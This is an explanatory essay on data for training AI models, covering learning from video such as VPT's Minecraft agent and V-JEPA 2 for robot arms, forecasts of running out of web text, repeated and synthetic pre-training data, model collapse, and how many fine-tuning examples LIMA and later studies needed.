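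Both kinds of image model were bad at recognizing movement. On a test of short clips in which people do things like push an object from left to right, DINOv2 got 50.7% and SigLIP 2 got 49.9%. The best version of V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, got 77.3%.

### What a video leaves out

Video seldom records the actions that caused what it shows. A recording of somebody playing a computer game, for example, contains every frame but no key presses. In text, the next word is what the writer did next, so a model that predicts text is already imitating writers. To imitate people in a video, a model also needs to know their actions, which somebody has to supply.

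Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to get most of these actions cheaply. The OpenAI group chose Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things, because people have posted an enormous number of videos of it online. Their agent played as people do, with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second. At that speed, an agent acting at random is very unlikely to complete even simple jobs. Chopping one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a program that attacked at random half the time would manage that about once in a billion billion attempts.

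The researchers first paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's actions from a stretch of video. It correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in play it had not been trained on.

Inferring a player's actions from video is much easier than playing. The inverse dynamics model receives the frames after an action as well as those before it, so if a block disappears, the player was probably hitting it. A model that plays receives only past frames and has to predict what the player is trying to do. In the group's comparison, inferring actions took about a hundredth as much data as learning to imitate players directly.

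Next they collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web and kept about 70,000. A filter removed segments with logos, players' faces or the wrong type of game, and it too depended on labels, since contractors had marked 8,800 images as clean or unclean. The inverse dynamics model then filled in the missing actions. A half-billion-parameter network trained on the result to predict each action from the frames so far, again with a −log p penalty. (Developers label text with models in a similar way, with different problems.)

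| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Imitation of 70,000 hours of web video | Chops trees, makes planks, occasionally makes a crafting table |
| Then imitation of web videos of the early game | 2.5 times as many crafting tables, no new skills |
| Or imitation of contractors building a house | 213 times as many crafting tables, plus wooden and stone tools |
| Web video, then reinforcement learning | Reaches iron ore and furnaces, but cannot smelt iron |
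| Web video, early-game videos, then reinforcement learning | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no reward; never reliably collects logs |

After imitation alone, the agent played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors. But it had learned enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. A diamond pickaxe usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions, and an agent with no prior training never gets far enough to earn a reward. The fully trained agent matched or beat people on iron pickaxes and diamonds, which human players obtained in 57% and 15% of games. People still did better on diamond pickaxes, which they obtained in 12% of games.

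Reinforcement learning also needed a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model, much like the one in InstructGPT. Without it, the agent forgot later skills while practising earlier ones, and progress stopped. This stage took 1.3 million games of up to ten minutes, or around 200,000 hours of play, almost three times as much as the agent had imitated. That much practice is feasible in a game but impractical with a physical robot.

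The method needed few labels, which may be its most useful result. Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play and used each model to label the same videos. Agents trained on those videos improved quickly as the amount of contractor play rose to about 100 hours, and barely improved beyond that. They put the cost of enough contractor data at about $2,000, while recording 70,000 hours with real key presses would have cost millions.

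Adding unlabelled video kept helping over a much larger range. Agents started making crafting tables only with more than 5,000 hours of video, and made stone tools only with the full 70,000 hours followed by fine-tuning. Some of the improvement at 70,000 hours may come from a larger network, because the researchers used a half-billion-parameter network there and a 71-million-parameter one for all the smaller amounts of video.

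Besides key presses, the videos also lacked any indication of which goal the agent should pursue. The researchers supplied goals by asking contractors to build houses and by writing a list of rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Users couldn't ask the agent for something, though early experiments with the videos' spoken commentary made it slightly steerable. The agent also had a very short memory. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that the agent's 128 frames of history covered just 6.4 seconds.

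### From internet video to a robot arm

Minecraft suits this method unusually well because all its players use the same controls. Someone cooking in a YouTube video has no such standard controls. The camera doesn't record how hard she grips the knife, and a robot with a two-fingered gripper couldn't copy her hand even if it did. Baker and colleagues suggested computer use as another good application, where people also act through keys and mouse movements.

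V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is pre-trained without inferring actions. Assran and colleagues assembled over a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and trained a network of up to a billion parameters to fill in hidden patches of each clip. A second copy of the network, again a slow-moving average, turns the complete clip into lists of numbers, and the first network predicts the numbers for the hidden patches rather than their pixels. The idea is that a model should learn where a ball is heading without having to predict every blade of grass behind it.

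Going from 2 million to 22 million videos and images raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point. A larger network added 1.5 points, and longer training added 0.8. In a separate comparison, selecting YouTube scenes that resembled the training material of four video datasets added 1.4 points. Three of those datasets are among the six tests, so some of the gain could come from choosing footage similar to the tests, even though the collection excluded the test videos themselves.

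To model the effects of actions, the researchers then froze the video network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings from DROID, a public dataset. The second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the current view and a proposed arm movement and predicts the numbers that describe the next view.

The paper calls these recordings unlabelled because training used no task descriptions, rewards or record of whether an attempt succeeded. But people steered the robot to produce the data, and each frame includes the position of the robot's hand, from which the researchers computed every action. The 62 hours therefore supply the actions that web video lacks, as the contractors' play did for Minecraft.

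To use the model, an operator gives it a photograph of the finished task. The program generates hundreds of possible movements, predicts the result of each, keeps the movements whose predicted results come closest to the photograph, and generates more like them. After ten rounds, the robot makes the best move, takes a new picture and starts again. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model pre-trained on over a million robot recordings and fine-tuned on all of DROID to imitate the movements directly.

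| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

We can't credit all of those large differences to the video, because V-JEPA 2-AC also searches for a plan before each move and Octo doesn't. For the pick-and-place tasks, the operator also supplied two intermediate photographs, and the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. Another comparison suggests that hours of video matter less than how a model uses them. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours, completed none of the pick-and-place attempts after fine-tuning on DROID. It needed four minutes to plan each action,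 even with a tenth as many candidates per round as V-JEPA 2-AC, so slow planning probably accounts for part of its failure.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, appeared in October 2026. It used a newer version of the frozen video network and enlarged the part that learns about actions to 8 billion parameters. That part learned from 6,692 hours of robot activity, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. Given one photograph of the finished state and no intermediate ones, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked up and placed one in 27%.

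The group also tested π0.5, which takes written instructions instead of photographs. It scored 53% on picking and placing, 5% on grasping and 0% on lifting. As the researchers say, the setups differ too much to rank the models. They guess that π0.5 failed at lifting because DROID consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks and rarely uses the word "lift", so a model that depends on the instructions in its demonstrations may not have learned what the word means. If so, the data is short of a particular kind of label, and more pick-and-place demonstrations wouldn't supply it.

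RoboJEPA's prediction error fell smoothly with compute, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the results for 4 and 8 billion quite accurately. The same curve suggests that the models are close to the lowest error they can reach with the current data and training. Training them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered that floor, so better data isn't the only way to improve them. Some skills, such as pushing an object towards a target in simulation, appeared only in models trained with at least about 10²² arithmetic operations.

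Models of this type may also be unable to learn velocity, however much data they get. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) argues that predicting a description of the next single frame can't teach a model velocity, since a photograph of a ball in mid-air looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling. The paper reports finding this limitation in published models, and a fix that separates position from motion. This limitation should matter more for catching a ball than for slowly putting a cup on a table, which is closer to what these robots have had to do so far.

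### Robot demonstrations by the hour

Most robot demonstrations still come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task, often with a handheld controller, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. RoboJEPA's dataset is tiny by the standards of web data, at 6,692 hours. It draws on 23 public datasets covering 12 types of robot, and includes some simulated and automated runs. AgiBot World contributed 2,734 hours, and a group of older collections known as Open X-Embodiment contributed 2,677. One person working full-time would need a bit over three years to record the full total by teleoperation, not counting the time spent setting up and putting things back, which is probably considerable.

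A newer method is to record people doing ordinary jobs with their hands, using a camera worn on the head. Software can estimate the position of their hands in each frame, which gives a rough record of their actions. This requires no robot, and people can work at normal speed. However, somebody usually has to arrange the recording, whereas web text already exists. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), for example, pre-trains on its own collection of first-person video, EgoLive.

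*EgoScale* (2026) increased this footage from 1,000 to 20,000 hours and found that each doubling reduced the error in predicting people's hand actions by about the same amount. This rule fit the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Real robots with dexterous hands also completed more tasks when their models had trained on more human video. The paper concludes that transfer from people to robots is fundamentally a matter of scale. That seems too strong given only a twentyfold increase in data, though more video clearly helped.

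*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) covers a wider range and gives success rates. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, a model with no first-person pre-training succeeded 69.5% of the time. With 100 hours of it the rate was 71.2%, and with 10,000 hours it was 80.0%. The researchers fit the results with a simple formula, where SR is the success rate and H is the number of hours:

SR = a + b log₁₀ H

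The two published rates imply that b is about 4.4, so each tenfold increase in hours adds 4.4 percentage points. If this trend continued, reaching 90% would take nearly 2 million hours. It may not continue, and the gains were larger in conditions unlike those in training, where a home robot most needs them. Even so, the first 100 hours of human video added less than two points to a model that already had robot demonstrations. In both studies, the researchers trained every model on robot data before testing it, so human video has so far made robot demonstrations more useful but has not replaced them.

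## Is the supply of pre-training data running out?

Developers of language models found trillions of words already online, whereas robotics researchers have to arrange for most of their data to be recorded. A December 2024 feature in Nature put the growth of usable web text at less than 10% a year, while training sets were more than doubling annually. If both trends continued, developers would eventually have trained on all of this text.

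### Epoch AI's estimate

The best-known forecast of when pre-training data will run out comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published it in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and changed it substantially in a 2024 revision.

The revision starts from the size of Google's index, which the researchers estimate at about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers simulated the uncertainty in each number and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

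Much of this text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues assumed, based on earlier filtering experiments, that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text after deduplication. They then multiplied the result by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. With middling values of 20% and a factor of three, 510 trillion tokens becomes 306 trillion. Epoch AI's published figure is an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

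The 300 trillion tokens include repeats. With the same mid-range values, there are only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. This distinction is easy to miss, and willdepue's *A Stargate for Data*, for example, gives 300 trillion as the amount of useful public text that exists.

The largest published training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to 332 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a second projection, based on how much computing power developers will be able to afford. Their median estimate is that developers will be using the full stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date moves to 2027 if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, using five times as many tokens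 per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence on training repeatedly on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate grew mostly because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text, and a new technique could change it again.

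Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 gives a rough idea of the size of training sets in 2026. It was trained on 30 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. Comparing only unique text is fairer, and the model's 29.2 trillion unique tokens are nearly 30% of the roughly 100 trillion in the stock. If the largest training sets had kept growing 2.4 times a year from the 15 trillion tokens of Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, they would have reached about 86 trillion by 2026, so MAI-Base-1's is well below the trend.

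Other companies may be in a different position from Microsoft. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their data because the developers hadn't reported the size of the training sets. Microsoft's total is also hard to compare with Epoch AI's estimate, because more than half of Microsoft's mixture is code and the estimate covers the text of ordinary web pages. Common tokenizers produce from 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte, so the same page can count for more than twice as much in one company's total as in another's.

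### Text that developers can't reach

Epoch AI's estimate doesn't exclude websites that block AI companies, and many now do. Nature describes how Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues audited the best and most widely used web sources in three cleaned collections. The share of tokens from these sources that was off limits to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

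Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block AI crawlers, but doesn't name the survey. This figure doesn't show a rise from Longpre's 33%, because it counts sites rather than tokens and covers only news. Blocking doesn't affect copies that companies collected earlier, and some owners will sell access. Exame puts News Corp's licensing deals at about $400 million and Reddit's at about $60 million a year.

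钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article from July 2026, describes AI companies ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time. At 100,000 words per book, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what MAI-Base-1 used. The companies presumably want the books for their quality, because the quantity is negligible.

Private text is far more plentiful than public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. They doubt that anybody will train on most of it, since that would violate users' privacy and the text is split among competing companies. Even if one developer got all of it, the shortage would come only about a year and a half later. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70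 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some languages and subjects already face a shortage. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A 1.3% share of Epoch AI's 510 trillion tokens would be less than 7 trillion before any filtering. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists good code, mathematical text and medical data as scarce. Microsoft's heavy repetition of its mathematical data is consistent with that scarcity.

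### Peak data

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that May, argued at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that computing power keeps growing but training data doesn't, because "we have but one internet", according to The Decoder. He called this "peak data" and compared data to fossil fuel. The Nvidia researcher Eric Tramel (2026) quotes him in a lecture as saying that pre-training as we know it "will unquestionably end".

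Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute should train on about ten times the text. A developer who can't find that much text can still train a larger model on the text available. Epoch AI calculates that with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute normally would, before the gains plateau.

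Events in 2025 seemed to support Sutskever. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February, and many people found it disappointing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) then estimated that GPT-5, released that August, had taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT had taken far more than the one before. (The estimate is Epoch AI's and doesn't come from OpenAI.)

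Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's shift toward fine-tuning to better returns, not to a lack of text. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for fine-tuning. Around September 2024, researchers developed new reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. To illustrate, a developer that spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on fine-tuning could now match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to fine-tune. OpenAI therefore had good reason to spend on fine-tuning even if it had plenty of text left.

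Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that continuing the old trend would have taken a pre-training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that the run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. He didn't expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027. A shortage of either chips or text would have stopped a company from enlarging its base models, so the pause after GPT-4.5 is weak evidence for peak data.

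Epoch AI also believes OpenAI didn't fine-tune GPT-5 even more heavily because that would have taken either more experiments than the company had time and compute for, or fine-tuning data that it didn't have. The second possibility would be a shortage of labels, which is a different problem from the one Sutskever described.

Pre-training seems to have started growing again in 2026. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, report in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that GPT-5.5, released in April, uses a new base model codenamed Spud, and that this was OpenAI's first increase in pre-training scale since GPT-4.5. They also report a new Anthropic base model codenamed Capybara. They cite no confirmation of these claims from either developer. According to the analysts, OpenAI and Nvidia did say that GPT-5.5 was "trained" on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips,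 but OpenAI used that cluster only for reinforcement learning, so we can't use its size to estimate how much text went into the model.

If the reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic still thought larger pre-training runs were worth paying for. But the reports don't indicate how much of the text was new, or how much people wrote. OpenAI told Nature in 2024 that it used synthetic data and non-public data from partnerships as well as public text, so a larger run in 2026 is compatible with Sutskever's view that the old method was ending.

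### Reading the same text again

Instead of finding more text, developers can train on the same text for several passes, called epochs. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much additional epochs help. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once.

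They summarised their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 91% |
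| 16 | 10.5 × U | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 36% |
| Unlimited | 16 × U | 0% |

This picture is optimistic because the formula assumes that extra epochs can't do harm. In the actual runs, models trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through, and the formula badly underestimated their loss.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value more directly, by training models of each size on fresh text as well and comparing. Suppose a model reads a billion tokens twice and ends up with the same loss as a model that has read 1.9 billion different tokens. The second reading was then worth 0.9 of fresh text. In their main experiments the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02. Later epochs lost value at a rate that depended on D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones at about this many epochs:

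R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

That is four or five epochs for a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for one trained on 300. Developers who train small models on a lot of text can therefore repeat it more times. Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, the added loss was roughly proportional to the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. Halving the unique text slightly more than doubles the added loss.

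When the amount of unique text was fixed, larger models reached their lowest loss after fewer epochs, with about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model and 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. Of the runs that repeated text and had a suitable comparison, about a quarter ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next was much worse than going through all of it before repeating any.

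The two studies disagree on how many times to repeat the data. Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss somewhere between 20 and 60 epochs with 100 million unique tokens, roughly what remains of one web collection after filtering for Basque or Slovenian. Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 5.3 epochs for 500 million tokens. The studies also used different training methods, so neither number is a safe rule for another model, especially one a hundred times larger.

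Better training methods can make repeating data a bit more useful. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly masked some of the text during training, so that the model didn't see exactly the same thing each time. They estimate that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

### Having a model rewrite the web

If varying the text helps, a developer can go further and have a language model rewrite it. For example, a program might give the model a web page about baking bread and ask it to turn the page into a maths problem with a worked solution. The model might write one about scaling up the flour and water for a larger loaf. The program does the same with millions of other pages, and nobody checks them individually. The developer then mixes the new text with original pages and pre-trains on it in the usual way.

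Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared instructions for rewriting pages. They took pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value, had a 1-billion-parameter model rewrite them, and mixed the results half and half with original pages. For each instruction, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens and gave it twelve tests.

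| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highly rated web pages alone | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best of the existing web collections | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-style passages | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.3 |

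Polishing the prose alone didn't beat good web text, but rewriting it into a format with questions, steps or tables did. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of tests, since two of the six test groups cover mathematics and tables. The result also fits the earlier finding that models learn a fact better from several phrasings than from copies of one sentence.

The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered once it had a billion parameters. Rewriting with a 27-billion-parameter model gave 14.8 on the maths format, slightly less than the small model's 15.3. This suggests that most of the gain came from the new format, because the larger model should have done better if the gain came mainly from knowledge that the rewriting model added. Since a small model is enough, rewriting takes fairly little compute, and the researchers went on to produce 486 billion tokens with it.

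Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested rewriting when training text was scarce. They gave each model only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, such as 2.2 billion tokens for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their system, SynPro, rephrases each document and also converts it into other forms. For example, it turned a sentence about the origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question and answer about where the method came from. They used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting models to write well, stay faithful to the source and concentrate on material that the main model hadn't yet learned. When the main model stopped improving, the system updated the rewriters and produced another batch.

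SynPro gave the benefit of between 3.4 and 5.2 times as much fresh text as simple repetition did. At 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, models trained with it did better than models trained on the same amount of text with no repeats. Yu and Xiong warn that this last comparison isn't like for like. They chose useful rewrites by measuring progress on FLAN, a collection of language tasks with instructions, and their final tests were mostly multiple-choice questions. The rewriting may therefore have given the model practice at answering questions, which ordinary web text offers less often. The largest model in the study had 2 billion parameters, so it's not known whether the gain holds at the scale where developers worry about running out of text.

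*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, using no ordinary web pages. The company Pleias and its academic partners built the paper's dataset, SYNTH, by expanding 58,698 Wikipedia articles from about 80 million tokens to almost 80 billion. One model wrote questions about each passage, with randomly chosen requirements for difficulty, style, language and type of user. Another used the passage and a related one to write answers with their reasoning. A fifth of the examples call for refusing, correcting a mistake in the question or expressing doubt, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to give one every time.

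A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could follow instructions without any fine-tuning. Two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs scored 16 to 17 points lower on multiple-choice tests, even after fine-tuning. On the same kind of test, the SYNTH model came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on far more text. It did much worse on tests that require broad knowledge of the web, as we'd expect from a model whose training data came from 58,698 articles.

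SYNTH still depends indirectly on web text and labels. A leading language model, which its developers built from web text and fine-tuning data, wrote the examples that taught the two helpers how to ask and answer. SYNTH moves some of what that model learned into a small one, so it can't show that a developer could build the leading model this way.

### Model collapse

Training on text that models wrote can cause a failure called model collapse. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a 2026 article in the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제, describes an experiment by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto. They trained a model on text, trained a second on the output of the first, and continued in this way. Rare cases disappeared first, and within a few generations the models were producing nonsense that no longer resembled the original text.

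Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned that rate exactly. If the next model trains on a thousand sentences from the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, the second model never mentions it, and neither do later models trained the same way. Common topics almost always survive this sampling while rare ones drop out, so each generation covers a slightly narrower range of topics than the last.

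The calculation also shows that keeping the original text in the training set prevents this, because every new model can still learn about the disease. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the damage. Niklaus and colleagues used original text for half of their mixture, while Yu and Xiong kept all of the original text and generated each new batch of rewrites from it. They also checked whether their synthetic text had become less varied and found that it still resembled the source.

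SYNTH has no original web pages in its mixture, but it ties each answer to a passage and uses the random requirements to force variety. The researchers added the requirements after finding that a single large model kept generating similar questions, phrased in similar ways, even when its instructions changed. They say this design reduces the risk of collapse, which is plausible, but they didn't train a long chain of models to test it.

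None of these precautions help with synthetic text that ends up on the web unnoticed. OpenAI said in 2024 that its models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or around 36 trillion a year, and people post some of that online. A developer who crawls the web in 2026 can't easily tell which pages originated with a person and which are a model's summary of another model's summary. Older crawls may become more valuable for this reason.

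### How long can the limit wait?

Microsoft left about half of its general web text unused in 2026. For that kind of text, the evidence doesn't support Elon Musk's claim, reported in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, that AI training had already used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge". Mathematics, good code and text in most languages other than English are already scarce, and developers are repeating what they have.

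Rewriting could push back Epoch AI's date, but filtering and repetition can't, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes both. If SynPro's advantage over repetition held for the largest models, which is a big assumption, the effective stock would grow to between 1,000 and 1,600 trillion tokens. With training sets growing 2.4 times a year, that would delay the date by 1.4 to 1.9 years. Villalobos similarly told Nature that ten times as much data would add only about three years.

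But training sets may no longer be growing that fast. If developers get more from fine-tuning, they have less reason to double their text every year, and nobody reaches the limit by the end of 2028. Unused text is also worth less than the text developers have already used. Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, going from 30 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.03. That extrapolation is shaky, but it suggests that a developer who runs out will face slowly rising costs rather than a sudden stop.

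Rewriting existing text also can't add information that nobody has written down. If one page on a rare disease is turned into a table and ten questions, a model will probably learn the page better, but it won't learn what the page left out. For that, developers need new text from people, or tasks on which a model can find things out by trial and error. willdepue argues that reinforcement learning has already given the industry more time by drawing on a new kind of data that a grader can score. That makes developers less dependent on web text, but somebody has to make more tasks and graders.

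## How many labels does it take to steer a pre-trained model?

Researchers at Meta published two very different answers to this question within two months of each other. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models whose training used 27,540 demonstrations and more than 1.4 million comparisons. Both groups reported good results.

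### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style to use with people, out of the many it can imitate. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it's right, a small set of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from a collection of language tasks, and wrote another 200 themselves. The prompts varied a lot, but nearly all the responses had the tone of a helpful assistant. They then fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on these 1,000 examples.

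The thousand examples contain more text than their number suggests. Going by the average lengths in the paper, the responses total about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than InstructGPT's demonstrations, and the wikiHow articles account for over half of that. Other people had also done much of the judging beforehand, since the researchers took answers from Stack Exchange only if users had voted them up to a score of at least 10.

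Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by a language model.

In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold, but the responses didn't improve. Filtering out poor answers raised the quality rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions.

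Similarly, Meta's Llama 2 group got better results from several thousand demonstrations by their own contractors than from millions of examples in outside collections. They stopped collecting at 27,540 because they judged that to be enough.

Later work also supports choosing examples carefully, though with far larger sets. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared the roughly 940,000 demonstrations used to fine-tune Tülu 3 with SmolTalk, a public set of about 1.1 million. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either set raised its average score on 14 tests from 42 to between 50 and 51. The researchers then combined the best examples from both into a smaller set of around 800,000, which matched or beat the originals on the main tests but was still 800 times as large as LIMA's.

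### How much information does fine-tuning add?

Counting examples is a crude way to test the hypothesis, because a wikiHow article and a one-word answer both count as one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* instead measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

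T is the task, δ is the target score and θ is the model's parameters. P is the program, including any prompt, training examples or extra parameters it contains. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers tried many programs and kept the shortest ones that worked.

On a test of school maths problems, three base models scored between 3% and 30% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78%, and much longer ones did hardly any better. The ability came from pre-training, since the same methods never got a copy of Olmo 3 7B with random parameters above 1%, compared with 68% for the pre-trained model.

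But a short program can still take many labels to find. The researchers counted only the finished program, not the search for it, which used a large set of training problems. Their results also show that full post-training does more than uncover abilities the model already has. The best score that any program got from SmolLM3, a smaller model, was 58% before post-training and 83% after it. Some of that gain may have come from the practice problems for this test that were in the post-training data.

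Critics of the hypothesis, including Lambert, had pointed out that on many tasks a model keeps improving well past a thousand examples. The paper addresses this by making the target score part of the definition. A few hundred bytes can be enough to reach 72% on a task even if 90% would take gigabytes, so the number of labels needed depends on the target score.

### Style without the knowledge

People's ratings can make a small set of demonstrations look more effective than it is. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA model got many of the maths questions wrong, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's responses to the maths model's when it judged them with the instructions from the LIMA paper.

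Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They collected conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online, and fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as at least as good as ChatGPT's. More training data brought the style closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model trained on 150 million tokens.

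The models' knowledge didn't improve in the same way. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT got 31%:

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

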